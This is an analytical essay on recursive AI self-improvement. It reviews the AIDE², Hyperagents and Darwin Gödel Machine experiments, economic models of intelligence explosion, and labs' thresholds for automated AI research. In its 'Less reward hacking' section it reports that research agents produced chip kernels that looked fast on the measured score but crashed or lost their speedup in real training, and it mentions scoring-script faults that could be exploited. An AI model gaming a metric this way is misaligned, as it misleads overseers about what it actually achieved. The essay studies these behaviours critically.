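Mathematics grading also resembles paper review. In both tasks, a model judges a document and returns one of a few fixed labels, and the initial solver fails on formatting. A test on a very different kind of task, starting from a solver that already worked, would be better evidence of how general the improver's skill was.

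### The earlier system's improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did not transfer their skill at improvement to a new domain. Zhang and colleagues took agents from five runs of the hand-adapted version on paper review and robotics tasks, and gave each 50 attempts to produce a mathematics grader. The median imp@50 was 0.0, no better than for the starting agent. They conclude that the agents' earlier success depended on the instructions people had adapted for each domain, rather than on a general skill at improvement.

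That seems partly right, but the test put these improvers at a disadvantage because the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instruction step, which people had designed for coding, still determined what to change. A good improver might fail if it received bad instructions. Testing the same improvers in the Hyperagents loop, where they could choose their own changes, would have shown whether they had learned anything useful. The result is better evidence that the fixed instruction step was a bottleneck than that the improvers were no good.

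### A faster start or a higher ceiling

In the transfer test, the improvers were frozen and had only 50 attempts. Zhang and colleagues also ran the full system, with editable improvers, on mathematics grading for 200 iterations. Runs that began with the transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch. The difference, equivalent to three of the 100 test problems, was not statistically significant.

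The transferred improvers clearly helped the system reach a good score sooner, but there is little sign that they helped it reach a better one. The difference between a transferred and an original improver was more than 0.6 with 50 attempts, but it had almost disappeared after 200 iterations of self-editing. The transferred hyperagents gained very little from the extra time, since they had already reached 0.630 after 50 attempts with a frozen improver.

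The original improver achieved almost nothing in 50 attempts while it was frozen, but in the runs from scratch, the system that started with it eventually reached 0.610. This suggests that the system repaired its own improver. Confirming this would require running the frozen improver for 200 iterations too, because it might eventually have found the right format by chance.

With five runs and overlapping ranges of 0.550 to 0.720 and 0.510 to 0.680, the true difference in scores could easily be zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a small lead is meaningful at this level because further gains get harder as scores rise, which would be a good argument if the lead were reliable.

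Another experiment better indicates the ceiling because it began with a working solver. The researchers combined a transferred improver with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that scored 0.670 on the test problems. After 200 iterations, the best version scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the problems used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Most of the gain came from giving intermediate grades more often, since the original had tended to grade solutions as either correct or worthless. The improvement on the human design is real but far smaller than the 0.630 gained from a broken start.

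The ceiling probably depends heavily on the parts that stayed fixed. All of these graders used the same base model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and a better improver can't make that model assess proofs beyond its ability. The human grades also limit what the system can learn, because it gets no credit for a correct grade when the experts were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible. They propose letting the tasks, evaluator and search develop along with the agents. They describe self-accelerating and unbounded improvement as possible for such systems, but none of their experiments shows either.

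## AIDE² and the test of whether a better agent is a better improver

In the Hyperagents transfer test, the improvers had an easy target because the grader they worked on started with a score of zero. Weco AI's "ignition test" of AIDE² was harder. Weco took a research agent that AIDE² had already improved, gave it the job of improving research agents, and compared it with the agent that had done the job before. The result was inconclusive, but few other experiments test so directly whether a better agent is a better improver.

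### A search inside a search

An AIDE research agent works on one task at a time. It starts from existing code, such as a program that trains a model, and builds a tree of edited versions. It can draft a new approach, repair a version that crashed, or refine one that works. After each attempt it receives a public score. When its budget runs out, it submits one version, which the evaluator scores on private data.

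The outer search works the same way, except that it edits the research agent's code. An agent's grade is its average private score on tasks from three families: machine learning, optimization puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

Hiding the private scores from the research agents affected which rewrites were accepted. Srikanth and colleagues report that about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the best agent so far on the public scores. If the outer search had relied on public scores, it would have accepted changes that did not help on new data.

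The fixed budget also matters because it covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the code. Extra attempts may explain much of STOP's improvement, but a rewrite of AIDE can't make more attempts unless it saves money elsewhere. The final agent did save money by giving the model a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others.

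### Seven rewrites in eight days

AIDE² accepted seven of the 99 proposals in the main run, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, the hand-built improver, scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so about 60% of the rise brought the research agent level with AIDE-human, and the rest took it further.

| Accepted at step | Proposals since the last acceptance |
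|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 28 | 22 |
| 39 | 11 |
| 47 | 8 |
| 63 | 16 |
| 85 | 22 |

None of the last 14 proposals succeeded. Five of the seven acceptances came in the first half of the run, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown, because at a steady success rate at least five would fall in that half almost a quarter of the time.

We would also expect some slowdown from luck. If all the proposals were equally good and only noise separated them, the next record would have an even chance of taking at least as many further proposals as the search had already tried. After the acceptance at step 28, the next acceptance would typically have come by about step 57. Three more came by step 63, which is a little better than luck would predict.

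The gains were small compared with the noise. Srikanth and colleagues plot the grade at each acceptance but give numbers only for the first and last agents. Based on those two numbers, the average gain per acceptance was 0.011. They describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between a proposal and the current best agent as within the noise.

The paper's list of rejected proposals gives some idea of the individual gains, because it shows how far each proposal fell short of the best agent at the time. These shortfalls imply that agents with grades of about 0.706, 0.744 and 0.754 were each the best at some point. The list combines three runs, so these agents may not all belong to the main one. If they do, the rise from 0.706 to 0.744, in one step or several, made up about half of the total gain, and the rise from 0.703 to 0.706 was too small to distinguish from noise.

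Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The three runs averaged 4.3 acceptances, close to the four or so that luck alone would produce if the further runs were as long as the main one. The improvements could still be real, since a few large ones could be worth more than many small ones. The held-out tests are better evidence than these counts, but they covered only the main run.

The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the fault rather than exploiting it, unlike EURISKO's H59. But the patch could still have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research.

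### The held-out benchmarks

The held-out tests covered four agents, including AIDE-0, the starting agent, and AIDE-47 and AIDE-85, the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85. ALE-Bench contains optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks in real research code. In WeatherBench 2, the agent edits the core of a physics-based weather model and is scored on how much the model's forecasts improve. The ± values are standard errors.

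| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE-0 | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE-47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE-85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The improvement over AIDE-0 is convincing. The comparison with AIDE-human is more mixed. AIDE-85 is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but AIDE-human is a weak baseline there because it did no better than the starting agent. The two are tied on FML-Bench and differ by about one standard error on MLE-Bench.

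The weather result is the best evidence of generality, because none of the selection tasks involved forecasting or physics. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in all three runs. AIDE-0 and AIDE-human each found a comparable solution at most once. AIDE-0's average is about what one success and two near-failures would give, so the evolved agents' main advantage was reliability.

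These scores are better evidence of returns than the acceptance dates are. Performance rose on all four benchmarks from AIDE-0 to AIDE-47. From AIDE-47 to AIDE-85, it rose clearly only on ALE-Bench, by 77 points compared with 177 before. The later changes may have been too specialized, or there may have been little left to gain on the other benchmarks. Either way, the 38 proposals after step 47 produced much less general improvement than the first 47.

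The new scaffold also helped other base models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE-85, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with AIDE-0. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the new scaffold's benefit, because 48 of AIDE-0's runs at this budget ended early when their prompts became too long for the model. On MLE-Bench, switching scaffolds made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

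### Less reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. To test for it, Srikanth and colleagues had each agent speed up kernels for AI chips. They gave the agent only the kernel's speed when run by itself, then put the kernel into a program that trained a real model. They counted it as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed more than 2% faster by itself but crashed or kept less than half of that speedup in the training program.

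AIDE-0 did this in 55% of 38 cases, AIDE-47 in 39%, AIDE-85 in 32% and the human-built agent, AIDE-human, in 39%. AIDE-85 therefore did it in only three fewer cases than AIDE-human, but in nine fewer than the starting agent, AIDE-0 (12 compared with 21). The definition also counts kernels that are legitimately fast in isolation but do not suit a training program, so some of the fall may reflect better engineering.

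Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's original July announcement, gives slightly different figures, a fall from 63% to 34%. It credits three defenses that the system built, including a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed that rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They don't claim to know which rewrites reduced the hacking.

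### Being edited and doing the editing

AIDE-human wrote every proposal in the main run. If *H* stands for AIDE-human and *a*ₖ for the agent proposed at step *k*, then

*a*ₖ = *H*(all earlier agents and their grades).

*H* has no subscript because it never changes. In STOP's formula, the previous improver appears as both the program doing the editing and the program being edited, whereas in AIDE² the improved agent appears only as the program being edited.

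AIDE²'s main run is structured like a mechanic tuning the same car a hundred times, always starting from the latest version. The car gets faster and each change builds on the one before, but the car doesn't get any better at tuning cars.

The main argument for still calling the run recursive is that the agent being improved does similar work to the agent improving it. AIDE-human and the research agent have much the same design, and both try to raise a score by editing code. One of the three task families consists of improving other agents' scaffolds, so the grade partly measures how well the research agent does a small version of the improver's job. The tested skill is therefore closer to self-improvement than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents fixed bugs in ordinary software.

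That is a good reason to expect that the research agent could do the improver's job, but it didn't do that job in the main run. The run meets the persistence condition and shows some generality, but it fails self-application and so can't show improver gain either.

The fixed improver also complicates the comparison between eight days of computing and two years of human engineering, because AIDE-human, which did all the editing, was the product of those two years. The eight-day run shows that Weco's engineers had built a tool that could produce a better agent than itself, at least on some benchmarks, but not that a system could have produced that agent in eight days without their work.

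Weco's own scale treats becoming a better improver as a separate level. iCompaas' *RSI Lab*, a web page for experimenting with self-improvement loops, quotes the four-level scale, which Weco published in July 2026. At "delegation", a system improves itself without help but more slowly than people would improve it. At "net positive", it does so more efficiently than people. At "ignition", a new version is a better improver than its predecessor on the same budget. At "inflection", the gains grow while effort stays fixed. Weco put AIDE² at net positive and judged that the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley–Gödel Machine and Hyperagents were probably at delegation.

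Ignition is close to what the improver gain condition requires. The scale has no separate step for self-application, so a system can count as improving "itself" at the net-positive level even when a different agent makes all the changes.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether AIDE-47, the best agent after 50 steps of the main run, was a better improver than AIDE-human. They ran the outer search three times with each agent as the improver. Every run lasted 50 steps and started from a copy of AIDE-47, so the two arms differed only in which agent did the editing.

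This is a swap test, like the improvement@*k* measure in Hyperagents. It is also the only part of the AIDE² experiments in which an improved agent edits its own code. Even here, the role of improver passes to an improved agent only once. When AIDE-47 produces a better agent, it edits that agent next and remains the improver.

The runs with AIDE-47 as improver ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those with AIDE-human at 0.782. AIDE-47's average reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human. Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive on both speed and final performance. They claim only that AIDE-47 showed no obvious loss of ability as an improver.

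The difference in speed is intriguing but weak evidence, because with three runs in each arm, one early success can move the average a long way. Steps 20 and 40 also seem to be readings from the finished curves rather than a measure chosen in advance.

The similar endpoints are hard to interpret because the main run also finished at 0.778. If about 0.78 is near the highest score any scaffold can reach on these tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, a better improver would reach it sooner and then level off, which is roughly what the curves show. But two equally good improvers could produce the same curves by chance.

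The test was so small that it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, says that AIDE² did not pass the test, and Noqta concludes that each generation improved the product but not yet the process. These accounts go too far if they mean that the process did not improve.

The test compares AIDE-47 with AIDE-human, which also limits what it can show. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to promote AIDE-47, since a promotion helps only if the new improver is better than the current one. But improver gain is about whether the research agent became a better improver than it used to be, so measuring it requires a comparison with AIDE-0. AIDE-0 might be much worse than AIDE-human at rewriting agents. If so, a tie between AIDE-47 and AIDE-human would mean that 47 steps of editing had produced a large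 improver gain, even though the result looked like no progress.

### How many runs would settle it

A rough calculation shows how far the test was from being able to give a clear answer. Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the final grade between runs with the same improver, and *d* is the true difference between the two improvers' averages, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

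*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*d*)² ≈ 16 × (*σ*/*d*)².

The standard deviation and the difference *d* both have to be guessed. A standard deviation of 0.010 seems reasonable, because differences of 0.004 to 0.007 already count as noise when grading a single agent, and whole runs also differ in which ideas the improver tries. If 50 steps normally add 0.025 to the grade and a better improver adds a fifth more, *d* is 0.005 and each arm needs about 64 runs.

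The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. It includes a small correction for estimating the spread from the runs.

| True difference in final grade | Runs per arm if the spread is 0.005 | If 0.010 | If 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 6 | 17 | 37 |
| 0.005 | 17 | 64 | 143 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 394 | 884 |

With a spread of 0.010, three runs per arm would reliably detect only differences of about 0.03 or more, which is roughly the final agent's entire lead over AIDE-human on the selection tasks.

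Running 64 searches in each arm would mean grading 6,400 proposals, compared with 300 in the actual test. At the pace of the main run, that would take about 17 months if the searches ran one after another. Running them in parallel would take less time but cost the same, and Srikanth and colleagues already describe additional runs as prohibitively expensive. Testing each run's final agent on the held-out benchmarks, which they would also want to do, would add to the cost.

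More runs wouldn't help much if the grade has a ceiling near 0.78, because the true difference in endpoints would be close to zero even if one improver were much better. A better test would start both improvers from AIDE-0, where there is more room for improvement, and use a measure of speed chosen beforehand, such as the grade after 20 steps. Weco already has three runs of this kind with AIDE-human as the improver, namely the main run and the two that accepted two and four rewrites. Researchers could add runs with AIDE-47 and AIDE-0 as improvers. Comparing AIDE-47 with AIDE-human would show whether promotion was worthwhile, and comparing it with AIDE-0 would show whether being edited had made it a better editor.

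## Returns per cycle and the line between recursive and explosive

A better improver can still add less per cycle than its predecessor did if the remaining improvements are much harder to find. So even if Weco's ignition test had shown that AIDE-47 was the better improver, it would not have shown that progress was about to speed up. Whether a recursive process stalls, continues or explodes depends on how the improver's gains in ability compare with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

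### A constant ratio between gains

The simplest model has a single number, *q*, the ratio between each cycle's gain and the one before. If the first gain is 10 points, the total after *n* cycles is

10 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹).

| Ratio | After 1 cycle | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 19.98 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 36.4 | 74.4 | 259.6 |

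At a ratio of 0.5, the total gain approaches but never exceeds 20 points. At 1, the system gains 10 points every cycle. At 1.2, it has gained about 260 points after ten cycles and nearly 1,900 after twenty.

The length of a cycle matters too. Suppose every cycle adds 10 points, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the last. The gains never grow, but in the model infinitely many of them arrive within two years. Shorter cycles can also hide shrinking gains. If each gain is 80% of the last and the cycle times stay the same, progress rises from 0.8 points a month in the first cycle to 1.3 in the second and 2.1 in the third. A chart by date would look explosive until progress stopped at two years, even though the total can never pass 50 points.

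### Reinvestment and recalcitrance

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, frames the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement each gain in intelligence produces when a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He again uses *k* from nuclear physics for this return. Improvement fizzles out if *k* is below 1 and continues steadily, like the growth of the world economy, if *k* is slightly above 1. An explosion requires *k* well above 1 and a short delay between investment and return.

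The argument for a fizzle is that many computing problems take exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so *w* units of work return only log(*w*). Using base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3. Reinvesting those 3 makes 1,003 units, which return 3.0013. The 3 added units increase the return by only 0.0013, so *k* is about 0.0004. Yudkowsky's counterevidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits the comparison is very oversimplified.

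Fermi's nuclear pile took two minutes to double its output because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a more general equation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does all the work itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, growth is only linear. If recalcitrance halves instead, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.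 *From AGI to ASI* notes that friction in finite systems usually bends such a curve into an S-shape long before then.

An online reading guide to Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, objects that the main reasons to expect low recalcitrance are one-off events, such as an AI taking over a stock of unused hardware. The case for sustained speed then has to rest on growing optimization power. This seems right, but Bostrom's equation can't settle much because he gives intelligence no unit, and any growth curve fits some history of recalcitrance.

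### Returns to software research

Economists have since tried to replace recalcitrance with something measurable. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson imagine that AI systems do all the research at an AI company while its stock of chips stays the same. They define *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when AI systems can do twice as much useful thinking on the same chips, for example because the chips can run twice as many copies of an AI.

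In one toy example, an AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency. The same chips can then run two AIs, which write two papers a month, and so on.

| Doubling | Fizzle: papers needed | Months | Explosion: papers needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Each time the workforce doubles, the work needed for the next doubling triples in the fizzle but grows by only half in the explosion, where the model reaches infinity after eight months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so the line between fizzle and explosion is at *r* = 1.

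Ideas get harder to find in both columns. In the explosion, returns per paper fall by a third with each doubling, while returns per month on the same chips rise by a third. So whether the explosion meets the condition of sustained returns, which compares gains "for equal effort", depends on what counts as effort. It makes sense to count only what comes from outside the loop, such as chips, money, people's work and time, because the extra papers come from the improved AIs and are therefore part of the feedback.

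Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the fuller version:

d*S*/d*t* = *a* × (*L*^*α* × *C*^(1 − *α*))^*λ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*S* is the level of software. *L*, the thinking that goes into research, rises in proportion to *S*, while *C*, the computing power for experiments, stays fixed. *α* is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. *λ* is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how fast improvements get harder, and the constant *a* sets the overall pace. In this model *r* = *λα*/*β*, and the median guesses of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25 give *r* = 1.2.

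The figure of 1.2 comes from one measurement and a series of adjustments:

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Efficiency also makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning add more | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware opens up new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

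The second step multiplies the estimate by 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead, with the other adjustments in proportion, would give a final figure of about 1.0, which is the dividing line. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and puts the chance of acceleration at about 60%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes that the evidence for increasing returns is suggestive but highly uncertain.

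The median case is also less dramatic than "explosion" suggests. After allowing for duplicated work, each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the speed would come from the initial jump when AI took over the research, which Forethought estimates at eightfold. Forethought also assumes that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so an *r* starting at 1.2 would drop below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits.

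### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sums up the balance in a number like the one that shows whether an epidemic is growing:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. Above 1, a small extra gain leads to larger ones in later cycles, while below 1 its effect dies away.

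If *a* is 3, *χ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 2, *R* is 0.75. A lab that raised *χ* to 0.8 by improving its review process would bring *R* to 1.2 without making its models any more clever. *R* can also rise when labs benefit from each other's gains. Suppose two labs each have an *R* of 0.6, but every gain at one also produces a gain half as large at the other. Together they have an *R* of 1.1, so their combined improvement could become explosive even though neither lab's would alone.

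The delay *τ* between an improvement and its effect on later research limits how fast an extra gain can compound. However much research a lab does, the rate can't exceed ln(*R*)/*τ*. With *R* at 1.2 and a delay of six months, the gain would take almost two years to double.

Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. In the basic model, a bigger budget speeds everything up without changing *R*, and a loop whose *R* has just passed 1 may amplify too slowly for anyone to notice. A feedback loop can also be important without being explosive. In one simulation, *R* never reached 1, yet feedback cut the time to a superintelligence milestone from 96 years to 74. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact years mean little.

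In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a closely related threshold and try to estimate the quantities in it. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

- *Research to efficiency*: about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
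- *Efficiency to capability*: about 6.5, if capability is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks.
- *Capability to research*: unknown, but it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported speedups that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. By this September 2026 estimate, the loop was not yet strong enough, but it was getting stronger.

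The threshold could be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency is not, the first elasticity is below 1 and the other two must compensate.

### Research that gets harder

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and coauthors. As Cunningham and colleagues summarize it, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate. They interpret the historical evidence on software and AI algorithms similarly, if they leave out the feedback from AI doing research.

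Bloom's finding shows that progress would slow if the research workforce stopped growing. It doesn't rule out an explosion, because the argument for one assumes that every improvement enlarges the workforce. Computer chips are a standard example of research getting harder, yet Forethought cites estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has halved the cost of computing power five to seven times, which is an *r* far above 1. Chip progress has not become explosive because a better chip doesn't do chip research, and new factories take years to build.

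### The compute bottleneck

Software research also needs computing power for experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that how much this limits progress depends heavily on how well thinking can substitute for computing power. If research output is the harmonic mean of the two, and both start at 1, even unlimited thinking can't more than double output while computing power stays fixed. If output is instead the square root of their product, a hundred times as much thinking gives ten times the output. Forethought's model uses the second, more favorable form.

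Whitfill and Wu used data on wages, staff and computing power at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. If it is above 1, a shortage of computing power need not stop an explosion, but if it is below 1, a shortage almost certainly would. They got 2.58 when they treated computing power as a plain input. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both rest on 27 data points and a rough guess at how much computing power went to research.

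Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones, and that some work, such as scaffolding, needs little computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. The first reply works only if small experiments are informative enough. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes the frontier model more powerful as well as the experimental models, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run stays the same.

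Training time is a related limit, since a new model can take months to train. A lab could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, it could use a 30-fold gain to make the run three times shorter and still give the model ten times the effective training. Training time would therefore slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments aside and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the research AI can already do, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks only people can do. If that share doesn't shrink, further efficiency gains help less and less.

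### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a broader case for friction in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential, for three reasons:

- Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set. Building a leading model means balancing many goals at once.
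- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher can direct three or four at a time, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.
- People will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

These are plausible descriptions of how AI labs work, but a loop can lose much of its potential gain and still be explosive. If *a*/*σ* in Burtsev's formula is 3, *R* is still 1.2 when 60% of every potential gain is lost. Forethought's model also allows for heavy losses from parallel work. With *λ* at 0.6, doubling the researchers multiplies effective research labor by only about 1.5. Lambert's frictions are reasons to expect lower returns, but the essay doesn't estimate their size, so it can't establish that returns fall below the line.

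Lambert also doubted that models would soon make the more novel discoveries that new kinds of AI might require. Since then, AI has produced hundreds of mathematics research manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs. This weakens the general doubt about originality more than the first friction, because a proof is either right or wrong, while a good AI model has to be good in many ways.

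### Which label returns belong to

Lambert's definition of recursive self-improvement requires each model to yield "even bigger improvements" than the last. Sunehag's test also requires continuing gains. Whitfill and Wu, by contrast, describe recursive self-improvement that fizzles when computing power runs short, and Yudkowsky's self-compiling compiler is recursive in structure but stops improving almost immediately. Cunningham and colleagues find the term used so inconsistently that they mostly analyze "self-sustaining acceleration" instead.

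| System | If recursion requires steady or rising returns | If only an explosion requires rising returns |
|---|---|---|
| Its improver gets better, but its gains shrink from the start | Self-improving | Recursive, but slowing down |
| Its improver gets better, and its gains rise for six cycles and then shrink | Recursive for six cycles, then not | Recursive throughout, explosive for six cycles |
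| Its improver never changes, but early repairs open the way to larger ones | Not recursive, if the definition also requires improver gain | Not recursive |

Returns per cycle seem better suited to defining explosive self-improvement than recursive self-improvement. Gains depend on how much is left to improve as well as on the improver, so they can shrink even as the improver gets better. If the definition of "recursive" required that returns not shrink, such a system would lose the label because its target was nearly finished, even though it still worked the same way. Nobody could apply the label after a few cycles either, since it would depend on future gains.

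The case for the stricter definition is that people worry about recursive self-improvement because they expect it to accelerate. If the term also covers a compiler that gets 25% faster and then stops improving, it can make a minor result sound alarming. But "explosive" already names the alarming case, and an author can describe the compiler as recursive with rapidly shrinking returns.

### Measuring returns without a ceiling

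Most self-rewriting agents, like STOP, are measured by a score with a maximum, which can't show rising returns for long. If an agent starts at 50% and gains 10 points, then 12, then 14.4, it would next have to gain 17.3 points to continue the pattern, which would take it past 100%.

Rescaling the score doesn't fully solve the problem. If an agent's score goes from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, its gains halve each time, but so does its error rate, which looks like steady progress. Which description is right depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. Close to 100%, a few errors in the answer key can also outweigh any real difference.

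Cost is a better measure. Burtsev fixes a set of tasks and a standard of quality, then tracks the lowest cost of meeting that standard at constant prices:

*x* = average of ln(*starting cost* / *current cost*)

If the cost of a task falls from $1,000 to $500 and then to $250, *x* rises by 0.69 each time. The scale has no maximum, although physical limits presumably impose one. The measure only covers tasks that the first system could already do at some price, so it misses entirely new abilities.

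Even when a measure has no ceiling, the scale, absolute or percentage, has to be clear in advance. If a system's efficiency goes from 1 to 2.25, 4, 6.25 and 9, its absolute gains rise every cycle, but its percentage growth falls from 125% to 44%. Cunningham and colleagues would class this as fizzling out. They would class the ratio of 1.2 in the first table as tending toward ordinary exponential growth, since the total ends up growing by a steady 20% per cycle. Percentages suit costs, because halving a cost doubles what a budget buys at any starting price. On that scale, an explosion would show up as a series of halvings, each faster than the last, on the same chips and with no extra help from people.

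Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year. But the number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments also grew rapidly in that period, so these figures don't show what the returns would have been if effort had stayed constant.

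## Thresholds set by AI companies and lawmakers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written thresholds for when their models need stricter safeguards. The companies can't wait for a clean measurement of returns at constant effort, so their thresholds use criteria that are easier to apply. Most depend either on whether AI could replace the company's researchers or on how fast its models are improving.

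### OpenAI's critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The Critical level is for a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

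A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is that the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that it causes a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At four weeks per generation, a year would bring 13 generations of models instead of two or three.

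The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody could apply the speed test as written. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two releases are equally large steps, or specify how long "several months" is. OpenAI also judges the result itself. In the safety document for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. The post proposes a halt when a model's time horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This threshold would be more precise, but it measures skill at tasks and has even less to do with recursion than the speed test does.

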